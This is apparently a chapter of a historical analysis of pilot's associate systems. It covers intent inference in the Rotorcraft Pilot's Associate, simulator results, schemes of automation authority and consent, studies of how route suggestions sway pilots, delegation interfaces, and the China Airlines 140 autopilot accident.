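Andes, in *Assuring Human-Centeredness in Intelligent Rotorcraft Cockpits*, presented crew intent estimation as a way to coordinate the functions of the whole associate. The estimator used templates, which are stored patterns of behaviour typical of a task. OPAL, the Air Force's program, searched for a reason for each action as it occurred, whereas a template can combine several actions that mean little separately, such as a sharp turn, a swing of the gun and a radio call. This should reduce false positives, but it delays help until enough of the pattern has appeared, and a crew under fire wants help straight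 away.

### Two minutes under fire

Miller and Hannen illustrated the system with a roughly two-minute scenario. The crew are flying towards an area they have orders to reconnoitre. Their maps show the route, the points they must pass and the lines that divide the operation into phases. The task "Actions on contact" is in the task network but is neither active nor scheduled.

If the sensors detect an unexpected enemy, the drill starts automatically, without any inference about the crew. But the sensors of the time could not detect small-arms fire. Suppose soldiers in a treeline open fire with rifles. The pilot sees the flashes, turns away and drops lower, while the copilot swings a weapon towards the trees and calls the other helicopters. The estimator matches this pattern to "actions on contact" and activates the task. The software has inferred from the crew's behaviour that there is an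 enemy, without a sensor report of one.

It still has little information about that enemy, because the crew's evasive action doesn't show what is shooting at them or exactly where it is. The drill therefore includes a sensor scan to find out, as well as a manoeuvre that makes the helicopter harder to detect and a "spot report" to tell headquarters about the contact.

The displays change to suit these tasks. Each crew member's three screens now generally show a sensor page, the map and a flight page for manoeuvring. The map zooms in, because the crew need detail about nearby terrain more than a view of the whole route. CIM replaces most navigation symbols with threat symbols, including those marking the areas where a known enemy weapon could detect or hit the helicopter.

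The crew then decide to fight. The estimator infers this and activates an attack task, with smaller tasks for choosing a position, selecting weapons, engaging the targets and assessing the damage. The copilot needs weapons information more than flight information, so a weapons page may replace his flight page. The equipment package recommends a firing position and explains it with nine scores based on the Army's criteria for such positions. The scores appear in a window on top of the map, which CIM tries to place where it won't cover the enemy.

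If the crew had only meant to swerve and carry on past the treeline, the same inference would remove the route symbols and zoom in the map just when they needed to find their way back to the route. The helicopter would still fly as the pilot commanded, but he would have to restore the map before he could navigate by it.

### Choosing a cockpit configuration

CIM recalculated the cockpit's configuration whenever the set of active tasks changed, though the crew only occasionally saw a difference. It first determined who should do each task. For example, the copilot could send a spot report himself, or the automation could either prepare it for his approval or send it without asking. CIM was to consider only the arrangements that the pilots had authorised beforehand, and they could mark one as strongly preferred.

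CIM then took the information each task required, in order of priority, and matched it to symbols, sounds and screen space. It estimated how much work the resulting configuration would give each pilot. A scoring formula combined that estimate with penalties for faults such as missing information, unexpected changes and unstable displays. If there was time, CIM tried other configurations and kept the one with the best score.

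Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack begins while the copilot's screens show the map, the sensors and the flight page. Leaving the screens alone carries a penalty of 8 points because he has no weapons page. Replacing the flight page carries 3 points for the lost flight information and 2 for changing a screen he was using. That total of 5 is lower than 8, so CIM makes the change. If he were also flying the helicopter, the penalty for losing the flight page might be 9 points, and CIM would leave the screens as they were.

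The formula settles these conflicts consistently, but its penalties depend on which task the system infers. If the system wrongly infers that the crew are attacking, it gives the copilot a weapons page he has no use for. Searching for a better configuration doesn't correct this, because the system scores every configuration against the same wrong task.

### Four buttons that showed the inferred tasks

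In earlier associate systems, the crew had no direct way to see what the software had inferred about them. A pilot might notice that a display was wrong, but he had to guess why. The Army's engineers added four small illuminated buttons to the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. Each had a line of text showing one of the following:

- the overall mission context
- the pilot's most important task
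- the copilot's most important task
- the most important task CDAS was performing

If an entry was wrong, the pilot could press the button to override it and enter a different task. In the treeline example, he would see that the software had started "actions on contact" and could replace it with the task of flying on. Without the buttons, he would have to restore the map's range, its symbols and any page that had changed, and CIM might rearrange them again at the next update because the wrong task would still be active.

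The button press is also a direct command, so the software no longer has to infer that part of the pilot's intent. The crew need to state their purpose only when the software has inferred it wrongly. But someone has to look at the buttons to catch an error before the displays change, and a pilot under fire is looking outside. He may not notice the error until the map has changed.

Four lines also leave out a lot, because each pilot can be doing several things at once and each button shows only the highest-priority task. An error about a lower-priority task would not appear there, though it could still affect the screens. A longer list would show more of these errors, but the pilots would have more to read.

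### Four crews in the simulator

Miller and Hannen reported tests that the programme ran in Boeing's full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Eight pilots took part, in four crews that trained and flew together as they would in the field. Over two weeks, each pilot received an average of 13.9 hours of classroom training and 10.8 hours in the simulator.

People played the roles of headquarters, the friendly artillery and up to three accompanying helicopters. They could send the crew new orders mid-mission, and the crew chose their own tactics. This was a much harder test than the recorded mission Rouse and Hammer had used for the Air Force system, because the software had to interpret what these pilots did as they flew.

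Each crew flew fourteen short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, half with CDAS and half with the equipment package alone. They then flew four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two in each condition. The experimenters varied which condition came first, so that practice would not favour either, and balanced the missions for complexity.

The Crew Intent Estimator worked only for "actions on contact", so the test did not cover the inference described in the scenario, that a crew had decided to attack. The team had also left out automatic task allocation for lack of time and money. The pilots were therefore judging mainly the display changes: page selection, symbol selection, window placement and map control.

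### Lower workload, for several possible reasons

The crews rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering six aspects, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. The average was 57 points with the equipment package alone and 46 with CDAS, about a fifth lower. Time pressure fell from 62 to 46, effort from 63 to 49 and physical demand from 54 to 40. Mental demand also fell significantly. Frustration fell from 53 to 46, but with so few pilots the drop could have been chance.

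The overall difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the eight pilots as separate subjects. Two pilots in the same crew fly the same missions and have the same mishaps, so the evidence is closer to four independent cases than eight. The pilots also knew when they were using the new system. A drop of this size across most of the scale is still encouraging, especially since an associate that worked poorly could easily have added work.

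It is much harder to say how much of the drop came from inferring intent. Turning on CDAS also turned on data fusion, the assessment programs and six planners. A planner that quickly finds a safe route saves work even if the software never infers what the pilot wants. To isolate the estimator's effect, the experimenters would have needed a third condition, with all of CDAS running except the inference from the crew's behaviour.

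Better equipment can lower workload too. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) reports a separate simulation for the same programme, which compared the advanced equipment package with a baseline package that had less equipment and shorter sensor ranges. Four crews flew four scenarios, and they rated their workload lower and their understanding of the situation higher with the advanced package. Neither package was an associate, so a fall in workload does not by itself show that a system has correctly inferred what its crew was trying to do.

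The pilots in Miller and Hannen's study also rated their own effectiveness in four kinds of mission task, and their ratings were more than half a point higher on a five-point scale with CDAS than without it. On the workload questionnaire, though, their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly with and without CDAS. Miller and Hannen suggest that the pilots may have judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had. That is plausible, and it shows why pilots' ratings of their own performance can't replace a count of targets found or helicopters lost.

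### How well the system recognised contact

After the last full mission in each condition, the pilots answered a questionnaire. They rated how often the system started the "actions on contact" task when the situation or the crew's intentions made it appropriate. The average was 4.15 out of 5, where 4 meant "frequently". They also rated how often it started the task when they had intended to continue past the threat. That average was 2.40, between "seldom" (2) and "now and then" (3).

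These numbers are pilots' ratings, not accuracy rates, so a rating of 4.15 does not mean that the system was right 83 per cent of the time. The share of wrong activations also depends on how often crews meet threats they want to ignore. As a hypothetical example, a crew might meet twenty threats and want to react to five and ignore the other fifteen. If the software started the drill correctly for four of the five and wrongly for three of the fifteen, the pilots could fairly say that correct activations happened frequently and false ones seldom, even though three of the seven activations, or nearly half, were wrong.

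The 4.15 has another weakness as evidence of intent inference. A sensor detection could start "actions on contact" without the estimator, and the question covered activations that fitted either the mission context or the crew's intent. The score may therefore partly reflect sensor detections. The best test of the estimator would be cases where the sensors detected nothing and the crew's behaviour was the only clue, but the reported ratings don't separate these out.

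The system had trouble with deliberate attacks. Miller and Hannen's planned improvements included a better way to stop the "actions on contact" displays, or to tell the crew's intentions apart, when the crew were carrying out a planned attack. Planned attacks and unexpected contacts both involve an enemy, hard manoeuvring and weapons pointed at a target. The difference is whether the crew expected the encounter. The mission plan contains some evidence of that, but only if the attack was part of the plan or the software has registered the crew's decision to make one.

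### Why pilots tolerated the mistakes

The pilots liked the four buttons, although some complained that they hadn't had enough training with them. On a scale where 4 meant "of considerable use", they gave the mission context 4.4, the pilot's and copilot's tasks 4.3 each, and the associate's own task 4.0. Miller and Hannen suggest that this display, together with the system's predictability, may have made pilots more willing to tolerate mistakes. This makes sense, since an error with a visible cause is easier to understand and undo. But nobody flew CDAS without the buttons, so the study can't show what they contributed.

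Three of the four display behaviours reached an average usefulness score of 3.5, the pass mark the team had set before the test. Pilots said they had to override or correct the displays between "seldom" and "now and then", and least often for the choice of symbols. Overall, they judged that the system frequently gave them the right information at the right time and that its behaviour was almost always predictable. The team planned to make window positions more predictable and to control the map's position and zoom more finely.

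Pilots could turn off any of the four display behaviours on a settings page, before or during a mission. All eight left everything on throughout the full missions. This is better evidence that they found the behaviours acceptable than a polite answer on a questionnaire, because a pilot who disliked the moving map could easily have turned it off. It is not conclusive, because the pilots had just spent two weeks learning the system and knew they were there to test it. A pilot might also have objected to a feature enough to correct it now and then, but not enough to turn it off for good.

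Miller and Hannen concluded that pilots will accept an associate that tracks their intent imperfectly. The results support this for display changes, which a pilot can usually reverse in a few seconds. They are much weaker evidence for tasks the software might perform on its own, because the test did not include automatic task allocation. Pilots may tolerate an unwanted map more readily than an unwanted report that has already gone to headquarters.

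The paper gave opinions because the team was still analysing the measured performance. Benes and Robertson later presented the simulation results in *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation* at the helicopter industry's annual forum.

### From the simulator to Yuma

Miller and Hannen had expected the flight demonstrations to begin in July 1998. The modified Apache Longbow, an attack helicopter with a radar above its rotor, made its first flight with the new cockpit on 2 October. According to Boeing (1998), Chan Morse flew it from the rear seat, and Jim Adkins monitored the flight from the modified front seat. For two hours they hovered and flew forwards, sideways and backwards, at up to 155 knots. The flight showed that the engineers had fitted the new cockpit to the helicopter successfully. Tests of the associate as the main control system for the mission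 equipment were to start later that month.

The crew could give many instructions by voice. Flight International reported that the pilot had to activate the voice system before speaking, which would keep it from mistaking ordinary conversation for commands. Because the pilot said what they wanted when giving a spoken instruction, the flying prototype could use direct commands for many tasks and infer the pilot's intent for the rest.

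Boeing planned full demonstrations in January and February 1999 at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, but the main series took place that summer. By late July, the company had logged more than 90 flight hours and expected about 50 more (Boeing, 1999). Journalists, officials and military leaders came to Yuma to fly in the prototype. In October, the company announced that two months of testing at Yuma had included more than 91 successful sorties, and that it had made more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August (Boeing, 1999).

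These flights took the associate further than the Air Force programme had gone. The software ran on a real helicopter with real sensors, vibration and radio traffic, and kept up well enough for a crew to fly simulated combat missions with it. This was a considerable achievement, since the Air Force's system had fallen far short of running in real time in 1988.

The flights provide little evidence of how well the system inferred intent. In its announcements, Boeing did not define a successful sortie or report how often the system recognised what the crew were doing and how often it was wrong. Crews also tend to rehearse the route for a visitor demonstration, which makes their intentions unusually easy to predict. The eight pilots' ratings from the simulator are therefore still the best public figures on intent recognition.

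Boeing stressed that the pilot could accept or reject any action the system suggested, so a new route or firing position took effect only if he agreed. However, CIM changed the displays without first getting his approval, and he corrected them afterwards if he disagreed.

Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power* reported during the testing that the Army and Boeing believed the system was ready to move to operational aircraft. But in its July announcement, Boeing said the technology was still in development and would need more tests before the Army could field it.

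### What other programmes took over

The contract ended after a sixth year, and Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reported that its results were going to an unmanned combat aircraft Boeing was developing with DARPA. The year after the Yuma tests, Ramon Lopez wrote in *Flight International* that the operator on the ground would use the associate to plan routes and carry out missions. Related software might later go into the aircraft itself, so that it could respond at once to a missile attack. The planners were easier to reuse there than the Crew Intent Estimator, because an unmanned aircraft has no crew on board whose movements could reveal their intent.

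Lopez reported that the Army also planned to fit the associate to 218 Apaches that it would rebuild from 2007. It was considering the system for the Comanche, a new scout helicopter, and for a command version of the Black Hawk transport. It had not decided whether to add it to the 530 Apaches covered by the two earlier contracts.

More direct descendants of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate flew first. The Army and several companies wanted helicopter crews to control a Hunter, a fixed-wing drone, from the air. *Hunter standoff killer team (HSKT) ground and flight test results* (Moreland, Ennis and colleagues, 2007) describes two products that reused the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate's decision aids. The Warfighter's Associate went into an Apache and the Mobile Commander's Associate into a command Black Hawk. Both helped the crew with the drone as well as with their regular duties. Directing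 a second aircraft leaves a crew with even less attention to spare, which strengthened the case for an associate.

In 2014, 15 years after the flight tests, as Aviation Week noted, the Army again sought a decision aid. In its request, *Cognitive Decision Aiding System (CDAS)* (2014), the Army reused the old name and asked industry for existing, proven technology to put in the AH-64E, the latest Apache. The request listed five areas: using weapons, planning routes, recovering from accidental flight into cloud, planning attacks and reconnaissance, and managing communications.

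Much of the list would have been familiar to the engineers of the 1990s. The Army wanted new routes around unexpected threats, recommended firing positions and automatic reports of enemy contact, but it did not ask for software to infer what the crew intended. For example, CIM had inferred the crew's task and zoomed the map to suit it, whereas the new system was to let the crew zoom quickly to wherever the targeting sight was pointing. The helicopter can measure the sight's direction, so the software does not have to infer why the copilot is looking there.

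The request gives no reason for leaving out intent. One likely reason is that the buyer asked for proven technology, and a route planner is far easier to specify and check than a program that infers intent. An engineer can calculate whether a route clears the terrain and leaves enough fuel, but checking an inference about intent requires finding out what the crew had in mind.

The War Zone reported that the Army had wanted such an aid since it first wrote the requirements for the AH-64E, then called the AH-64D Block III. The aid arrived with Version 6 of the AH-64E. In 2019 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that pilots found Version 6 easier to use than Version 4 and had a lighter workload. Version 6 also had a better daytime sight, improved radar and new equipment for locating enemy radars, and DOT&E did not say how much of the improvement came from the decision aid.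 The U.S. Army began fielding Version 6 in January 2021 and described its decision aid as the first of its kind, although an Apache had flown over Arizona with a system of the same name more than twenty years earlier.

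## How much an associate may do on an inference: authority and trust, 1988 to 2007

Software that has inferred a pilot's goal can act on that inference by zooming a map or turning the aircraft. Engineers agreed early on that the pilot should be in command, but they still had to decide what the software should do when there was good reason to act and the pilot had not asked for anything.

### The Human-Electronic Crew workshops

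In April 1987, US Air Force representatives gave a paper in London, and again in Swansea, on sharing cockpit work between a pilot and an "electronic crewmember". Both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the two could really be called a team, and why a pilot was needed at all. According to the proceedings published by Wright Laboratory, these questions led to a series of workshops called "The Human-Electronic Crew". The 1988 workshop was about whether the human and the machine could work together, and the 1990 workshop was about whether the team was maturing. The third, held in Cambridge, England, in September 1994, was on the question "Can We Trust the Team?"

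The organisers limited attendance to 60 and, after 27 papers, split the pilots, cockpit designers and AI specialists into six mixed groups. Their questions included whether any decisions should never be entrusted to the human and machine together, and what checks to place on the pair. They were concerned with the trust of "higher authorities" as well as the pilot's. A commander has to rely on decisions a pilot made partly on a computer's advice.

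Group Captain G. A. Miller, who sponsored human-factors research at the UK Ministry of Defence, gave the keynote address. He said the question of why aircrew must be in command was easy to answer. He also wanted future aircraft to share the pilot's intellectual work, which raised harder questions, such as what kind of human team designers should copy and how far its members should trust each other.

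The aircrew at the meeting wanted decision aids to give them information relevant to their own decision criteria, and did not want to become button pushers in a secondary role. But missions were becoming so complex, and crews so small, that they would probably need some automated help with making the decisions. The human-factors specialists thought the technology for the planned displays and decision aids already existed. The automation specialists replied that this was only superficially true, and the software designers pointed out that nobody had integrated the parts or shown that the whole system could run in real time.

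The aircrew would accept an electronic crew member only if it never surprised them and they were always in charge. These conditions are hard to meet together in practice. Software that asks permission for everything will never surprise the pilot, but he will spend much of the flight answering its requests.

### What consent costs

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes automation as a continuum from full manual control to functions delegated so completely that the pilot cannot see them operating. It cites a ten-level scale that McDaniel proposed in 1988. At level 6, "consent automation", the machine displays the action it is about to take and waits for the pilot to agree. At level 9, it carries out a series of operations that the pilot can watch but not change.

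Designers of adaptive systems generally preferred systems that acted only with the operator's consent. Those working on the Pilot's Associate considered consent crucial, both to keep the pilot aware of what was going on and to get him to accept the system. They envisaged it acting without consent only when failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences.

Parasuraman and colleagues point out that asking for consent affects the pilot's workload. To take invented figures, if an associate asks for 30 decisions in ten minutes and each takes four seconds, the pilot spends two minutes answering. If he agrees to everything to save time, his consent is no longer a check on the software.

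### Adaptive aiding and its hazards

Adaptive aiding means changing how much the machine helps according to the pilot's current need or workload. Fixed automation can leave a pilot out of practice and unaware of what the aircraft is doing when he suddenly has to take over. Supporters of adaptive aiding hoped to avoid this by having the machine help only when the pilot was overloaded, so that he would do the job himself the rest of the time and stay involved.

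Parasuraman and colleagues list four ways of deciding when to change the help a pilot gets: critical events, measurements of the pilot's workload, physiological measurements, and models of the pilot's performance. All four require interpreting what is measured. A fast heartbeat, for example, does not show which task is causing the strain.

The mildest hazard is a display that changes without the pilot asking. A pilot who looks down to check the fuel and finds a threat map has to work out where the fuel figure went, and perhaps why. The helicopter crews who tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate mostly tolerated such changes, but they could see which task the system had inferred and correct it.

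It is worse if the software infers the wrong task and removes information the pilot needs. He may not notice, because a missing item attracts less attention than a wrong one. If a weapons page wrongly replaces his fuel page, for example, everything on it may be accurate, but it will not show that his fuel is low.

The pilot can also lose track of who is doing what. If the associate takes over the radio while he is busy and hands it back when his workload drops, he may think for a few minutes that it is still answering calls. Control can also pass back and forth repeatedly, because the associate's help lowers the pilot's workload, which ends the help and raises the workload again. Engineers can use separate workload thresholds for starting and stopping, or a minimum period of help, but then the help will sometimes continue after the pilot wants the job back.

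There was little evidence about how serious these hazards were. Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that design guidelines rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and opinion, and that little work showed whether pilots could use adaptive aids efficiently. They left open whether the Pilot's Associate would avoid the problems of conventional automation.

### The Cognitive Cockpit's levels of authorisation

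Robert Taylor, who co-chaired the 1994 workshop, later worked on the Cognitive Cockpit, a British defence research project that began in the late 1990s. One part estimated the pilot's mental state from physiological signals and behaviour, another assessed the situation and recommended actions, and a third tracked the pilot's tasks and adjusted the automation. Taylor and his colleagues let the pilot limit the system's authority through a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, or PACT.

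PACT has a fully manual mode, a fully automatic mode, and four numbered levels of assistance between them. The right-hand column shows how each one works for a change of route around a newly detected missile site.

| Level | What the computer may do | How the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing on its own; the pilot has full control | The pilot works out a new route and enters it |
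| 1. At call | Advise, but only if he asks | He asks for a route, then enters it himself |
| 2. Advisory | Advise without being asked | A suggested route appears, and he decides whether to enter it |
| 3. In support | Advise, and act if he authorises it | A suggested route appears, and the computer loads it if he agrees |
| 4. Direct support | Act unless he revokes the action | The computer announces the route and loads it unless he stops it |
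| Automatic | Act with full autonomy, though he can interrupt | The computer loads the route |

The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. If the pilot does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 3 but acts at level 4. This difference matters most when the pilot is overloaded and too busy to respond.

The pilot could set different levels for different tasks, so the computer might handle decoys automatically but only advise on routes. He could choose the levels while planning the mission and change them in flight. He could also agree to rules under which the system would change the levels itself, for example when an enemy radar started tracking him. This was still adaptive aiding, but he knew beforehand what might change and when.

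PACT sets who has authority over a task once the system has inferred which task is in progress, but it cannot correct a wrong inference. If the pilot has authorised automatic help for evasion and the software mistakes a turn for the start of an evasive manoeuvre, it will act within its authority and still do something he doesn't want. Level 2 is less safe than it looks, because the system's advice can affect the pilot's decisions even though he makes all of them.

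### When the computer suggests a poor route

Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, tested how a computer's suggestions affect pilots' choices. Together with Chuck Layton and Tom Bihari, they had built a planning tool for airliners already in flight. One screen showed a map with the weather and possible routes, and another gave the time, fuel and altitudes for each leg. Thirty airline pilots from eight airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of flying experience. The experimenters randomly assigned ten to each of three versions:

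- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in the altitudes, times and fuel.
- **Route constraints.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer would find the shortest route that met them.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The pilot had both of those tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the outset, based on no turbulence and no rain.

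Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. The pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud as they decided what the aircraft should do.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. The computer proposed a reasonable route north of the storms. Only two of the ten pilots who had to sketch a route chose it, and six went further north for safety, a significant difference from the other groups. Smith and colleagues attribute this to sketching, which required pilots to examine the navigation points near the storm. There they saw how close the shorter path came to it and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others checked a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

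In the second case, the computer's help improved the pilots' choice of route. Four of the ten pilots using the sketching tool went south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel than going north. Three of them had never looked at the winds. Only one pilot with the constraints tool went south, and none did with automatic suggestions.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the computer's default route was a poor one. The computer's search treated the weather forecast as certain, so its default settings produced an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily grow together. A western route was safer. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who had the constraints tool and four of the ten who received the automatic suggestion.

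Smith and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for why the four pilots chose the computer's route. Nine of the ten pilots in their group worked out routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either other group. Several rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, then fell back on the computer's route without examining the storms beside it as closely.

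They conclude that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That ratio is correct for the sample, but it compares four pilots with one, and they report no significance test for the difference. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 30 per cent of the time if the two versions had the same effect. The evidence that suggestions change how pilots evaluate a route is much stronger in the first case, where none of the choices was bad.

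The experimenters deliberately chose a case in which the advice was poor, so the 40 per cent figure also does not estimate how often advice misleads pilots in service. Removing the advice does not solve the problem either. One pilot who sketched a route arrived at the same eastern one, choosing each next point without comparing the whole route with a western one. Another sketching pilot went east around the entire storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than the reasonable western route needed.

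The fourth case had no clear right answer. Pilots could pass an isolated Texas storm to the north, which was slightly quicker, or to the south, which gave more protection if the storm moved. Ten pilots, from all three groups, chose the south. Smith and colleagues considered such differences in preference a strong reason to let pilots work out their own routes even when the computer suggests one.

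*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help to plan flights. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both groups and concluded that a suggestion given early in a person's evaluation can influence how they assess the situation as well as which solution they pick. This influence undermines the usual safeguard for software that may fail in unforeseen cases, which is to leave the final decision to a person.

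Smith and colleagues proposed showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that he might still fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. The question remains unresolved. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared finished recommendations with continuous support during the decision, in a study where 32 professional pilots had to divert to another airport.

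### Advice that comes back as evidence

An associate that infers a pilot's goals from his actions may mistake the effect of its own advice for evidence of those goals. Suppose it suggests an eastern route because it has tentatively inferred that he wants to reach the target quickly. He has little time, sees nothing obviously wrong with the route, and turns east. The associate treats the turn as confirmation that he wants speed. It then displays information for a fast arrival, removes some of the information he would need to reconsider the route, and bases its next suggestion on the same assumption.

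The error is in how much weight the software gives the turn. Let there be two equally likely goals, speed and safety. Without advice, suppose that 80 per cent of pilots who want speed turn east, and 20 per cent of those who want safety. An eastward turn then raises the probability of the speed goal from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose the computer recommends east, and the figures become 90 and 60 per cent. The same turn should raise the probability only to 60 per cent, because many pilots who want safety are also turning east. Software that ignores its own influence will still report 80. (These numbers are invented.)

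A pilot who accepts a route usually intends to fly it, even if the computer suggested it. His acceptance is good evidence of his plan but weaker evidence of the goal behind it. One pilot in the third case took the computer's eastern route and said afterwards that he would prefer the western one. An associate watching him could reasonably have inferred that he preferred the eastern route. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route unaided also changed his mind in the debriefing, so a choice can misrepresent what a pilot wants even when the computer gave no advice.

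The flight-planning experiments measured how advice affected pilots' choices, but not how those choices affected the software's inferences, because the planning tool inferred nothing from them. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate both gave advice and inferred intent, but its published ratings do not separate what crews did on its advice from what they did unprompted. A proper test would put pilots in the same situations with and without advice, establish their goals independently of the software, and check whether the software's confidence in its inferences exceeded their accuracy when it had given advice.

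Rouse and Hammer found that accepted proposals in the Pilot's Associate hid faults in the inference rules, which mainly misled the people testing the system. Here the error affects the pilot too. A designer could reduce it by recording which actions followed a suggestion and giving them less weight, but would need to know how persuasive the suggestion was.

### Delegation: the pilot states the goal

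Christopher Miller, who had worked on the helicopter associate, and Raja Parasuraman set out the main alternative in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They proposed that people should delegate to the machine as they would to a trained subordinate, instead of having it infer their goal and adapt itself. Their interface, Playbook, is named after a sports team's book of rehearsed plays. Calling a play by name starts a complex activity that everyone already understands, and the caller can change the details.

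The supervisor can give a goal, prescribe a full or partial plan, require or forbid particular actions, or set priorities for when aims conflict. For example, a pilot controlling a drone might tell it to watch a bridge until noon, stay south of the river, and prioritize staying undetected over getting good pictures. The software fills in the route, altitude and sensor settings, and reports if it cannot meet the instructions. It needs much the same hierarchy of goals, plans and actions as an associate, but it works down from a stated goal rather than up from an observed action.

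Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between the operator's workload and the machine's unpredictability. When software makes more of the decisions, the operator has less to do but is less able to tell what it will do. Adaptive aiding reduces the workload but makes the machine somewhat less predictable, whereas delegation makes it more predictable but leaves the operator with some extra work. An operator who delegates can still hand over a great deal, but chooses when to do so.

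In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues published experiments in which people supervised simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The players did better when they could combine automated plays with manual control, though their workload was slightly higher. In another experiment, flexible interfaces helped people who supervised four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. This fits the objection to delegation that an overloaded person has no time to give instructions.

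Delegation also does not prevent poor advice. The constraints tool in the flight-planning experiment was a simple form of delegation, in which the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and the computer found a route. It returned the dangerous eastern route when the pilot asked for no turbulence or rain, and the better western one when he allowed light turbulence and rain. The computer had the pilot's request and still suggested a poor route because it did not account for the uncertainty in the forecast.

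### Four seconds

In one invented case, the pilot cannot tell the associate anything. Two fighters are flying low when a sensor on one reports a missile coming from the left, four seconds from impact. The associate calculates that the best defence is to release flares and turn hard left, towards the missile. At that moment the pilot rolls right. He may be following his route, unaware of the missile. Or he may have seen it and be turning right to avoid the other fighter, which is on his left, where the software has lost track of it. Taking over the turn could save him if he is unaware of the missile, but could kill both pilots if he is avoiding the other fighter.

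Under a strict consent rule, the associate displays the left turn and waits. If the pilot needs two seconds to notice and read the message and a third to answer, one second remains for the manoeuvre. He will probably not answer, and the aircraft will keep turning right. That is correct if he is avoiding the other fighter, but wrong if he has not noticed the missile. At PACT's level 4, the associate turns left unless he stops it, and he has almost no time to do so, which reverses both results.

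Both acting and failing to act could be fatal here. The exception allowed on the Pilot's Associate seems to apply, but it gives the wrong guidance because it covers only the danger of waiting. An adaptive aid that took over whenever workload was high would have the same defect, and the pilot might not realise that it had taken the controls. Showing him several options, as Smith and colleagues recommend for route planning, would not help here. A single urgent instruction might even lead him to turn left before he remembered the other fighter, and the associate could then record the turn as his own choice.

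Delegation works better if the pilot does it in advance. Before take-off, he could authorise the aircraft to release flares at any launch warning and forbid it to take over the steering while he is flying in formation. Releasing flares requires no inference about what he wants, and doing so in error wastes a few and may reveal his position. Someone still has to decide about the turn. The pilot's instruction protects the other fighter, but it leaves him with only the flares and his own right turn if he has not seen the missile.

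A more exact rule would compare how likely each mistake was and how much harm it would do, a calculation that later probabilistic systems could attempt. In this case, the result would depend on how likely it was that the pilot had seen something the aircraft's sensors had not detected.

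## Assumptions about the pilot built into aircraft in service, 1994 to 2026

A pilot model is whatever a system assumes about what its pilot wants, knows or will do. An aircraft can have one without any software that infers the pilot's goals. Engineers build one in whenever they decide how hard a pilot must push before the autopilot disconnects, or how many seconds a crew will take to notice a fault. Few people call such a number a model. It is in a control computer or a safety assessment, and the pilots it describes may not know it exists.

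The four systems below are an Airbus autopilot, Boeing's MCAS, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance and Garmin's Autoland. Their history can show what happens when a system moves the aircraft based on an assumption about the pilot. Trials of pilot's associates offer little evidence on that, because those systems mostly changed screens and gave advice. None of the four is an associate, since each does one job and none chooses displays to suit the crew's plans or keeps a record of their goals. Their history therefore can't show how often an associate would misread its pilot, or that one would have saved anybody. It also can't show how common bad assumptions are, since two of the four were included because aircraft crashed.

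### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300-600R by hand towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go levers, switches on the throttles that command a go-around. Thrust rose, the aircraft levelled off for about 15 seconds, and it was soon too high for the approach. The captain told him to cancel the mode and descend. The first officer pushed the control column forward and, while pushing, switched on the autopilot, which engaged in go-around mode. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes what happened next.

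Two surfaces on the tail control the A300's pitch. The column moves the elevator, a hinged section at the back. The autopilot can also tilt the whole horizontal stabiliser, which is in front of the elevator and has about three times its area. While the first officer used the elevator to lower the nose, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser as far as it would go to raise the nose. For a time the two roughly cancelled out, which hid the problem. He tried the electric trim switch, which normally moves the stabiliser to relieve the load on the column, but the switch doesn't work while the autopilot is on.

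The autopilot disengaged at about 700 feet, and the stabiliser stayed where it was. A separate protection against stalling then increased the thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, this raised the nose further. The captain took over, found that even full forward column would not hold the nose down, and decided to go around, which added more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

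In most modes, the autopilot already disconnected if the pilot pushed the column with a force of more than 15 kilograms, a crude way of inferring that he wanted control. But in land and go-around modes, force on the column did not disconnect it. The pilot could overpower the autopilot's hold on the elevator, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. According to the FAA, the designers assumed that a crew would not apply force against an engaged autopilot for long.

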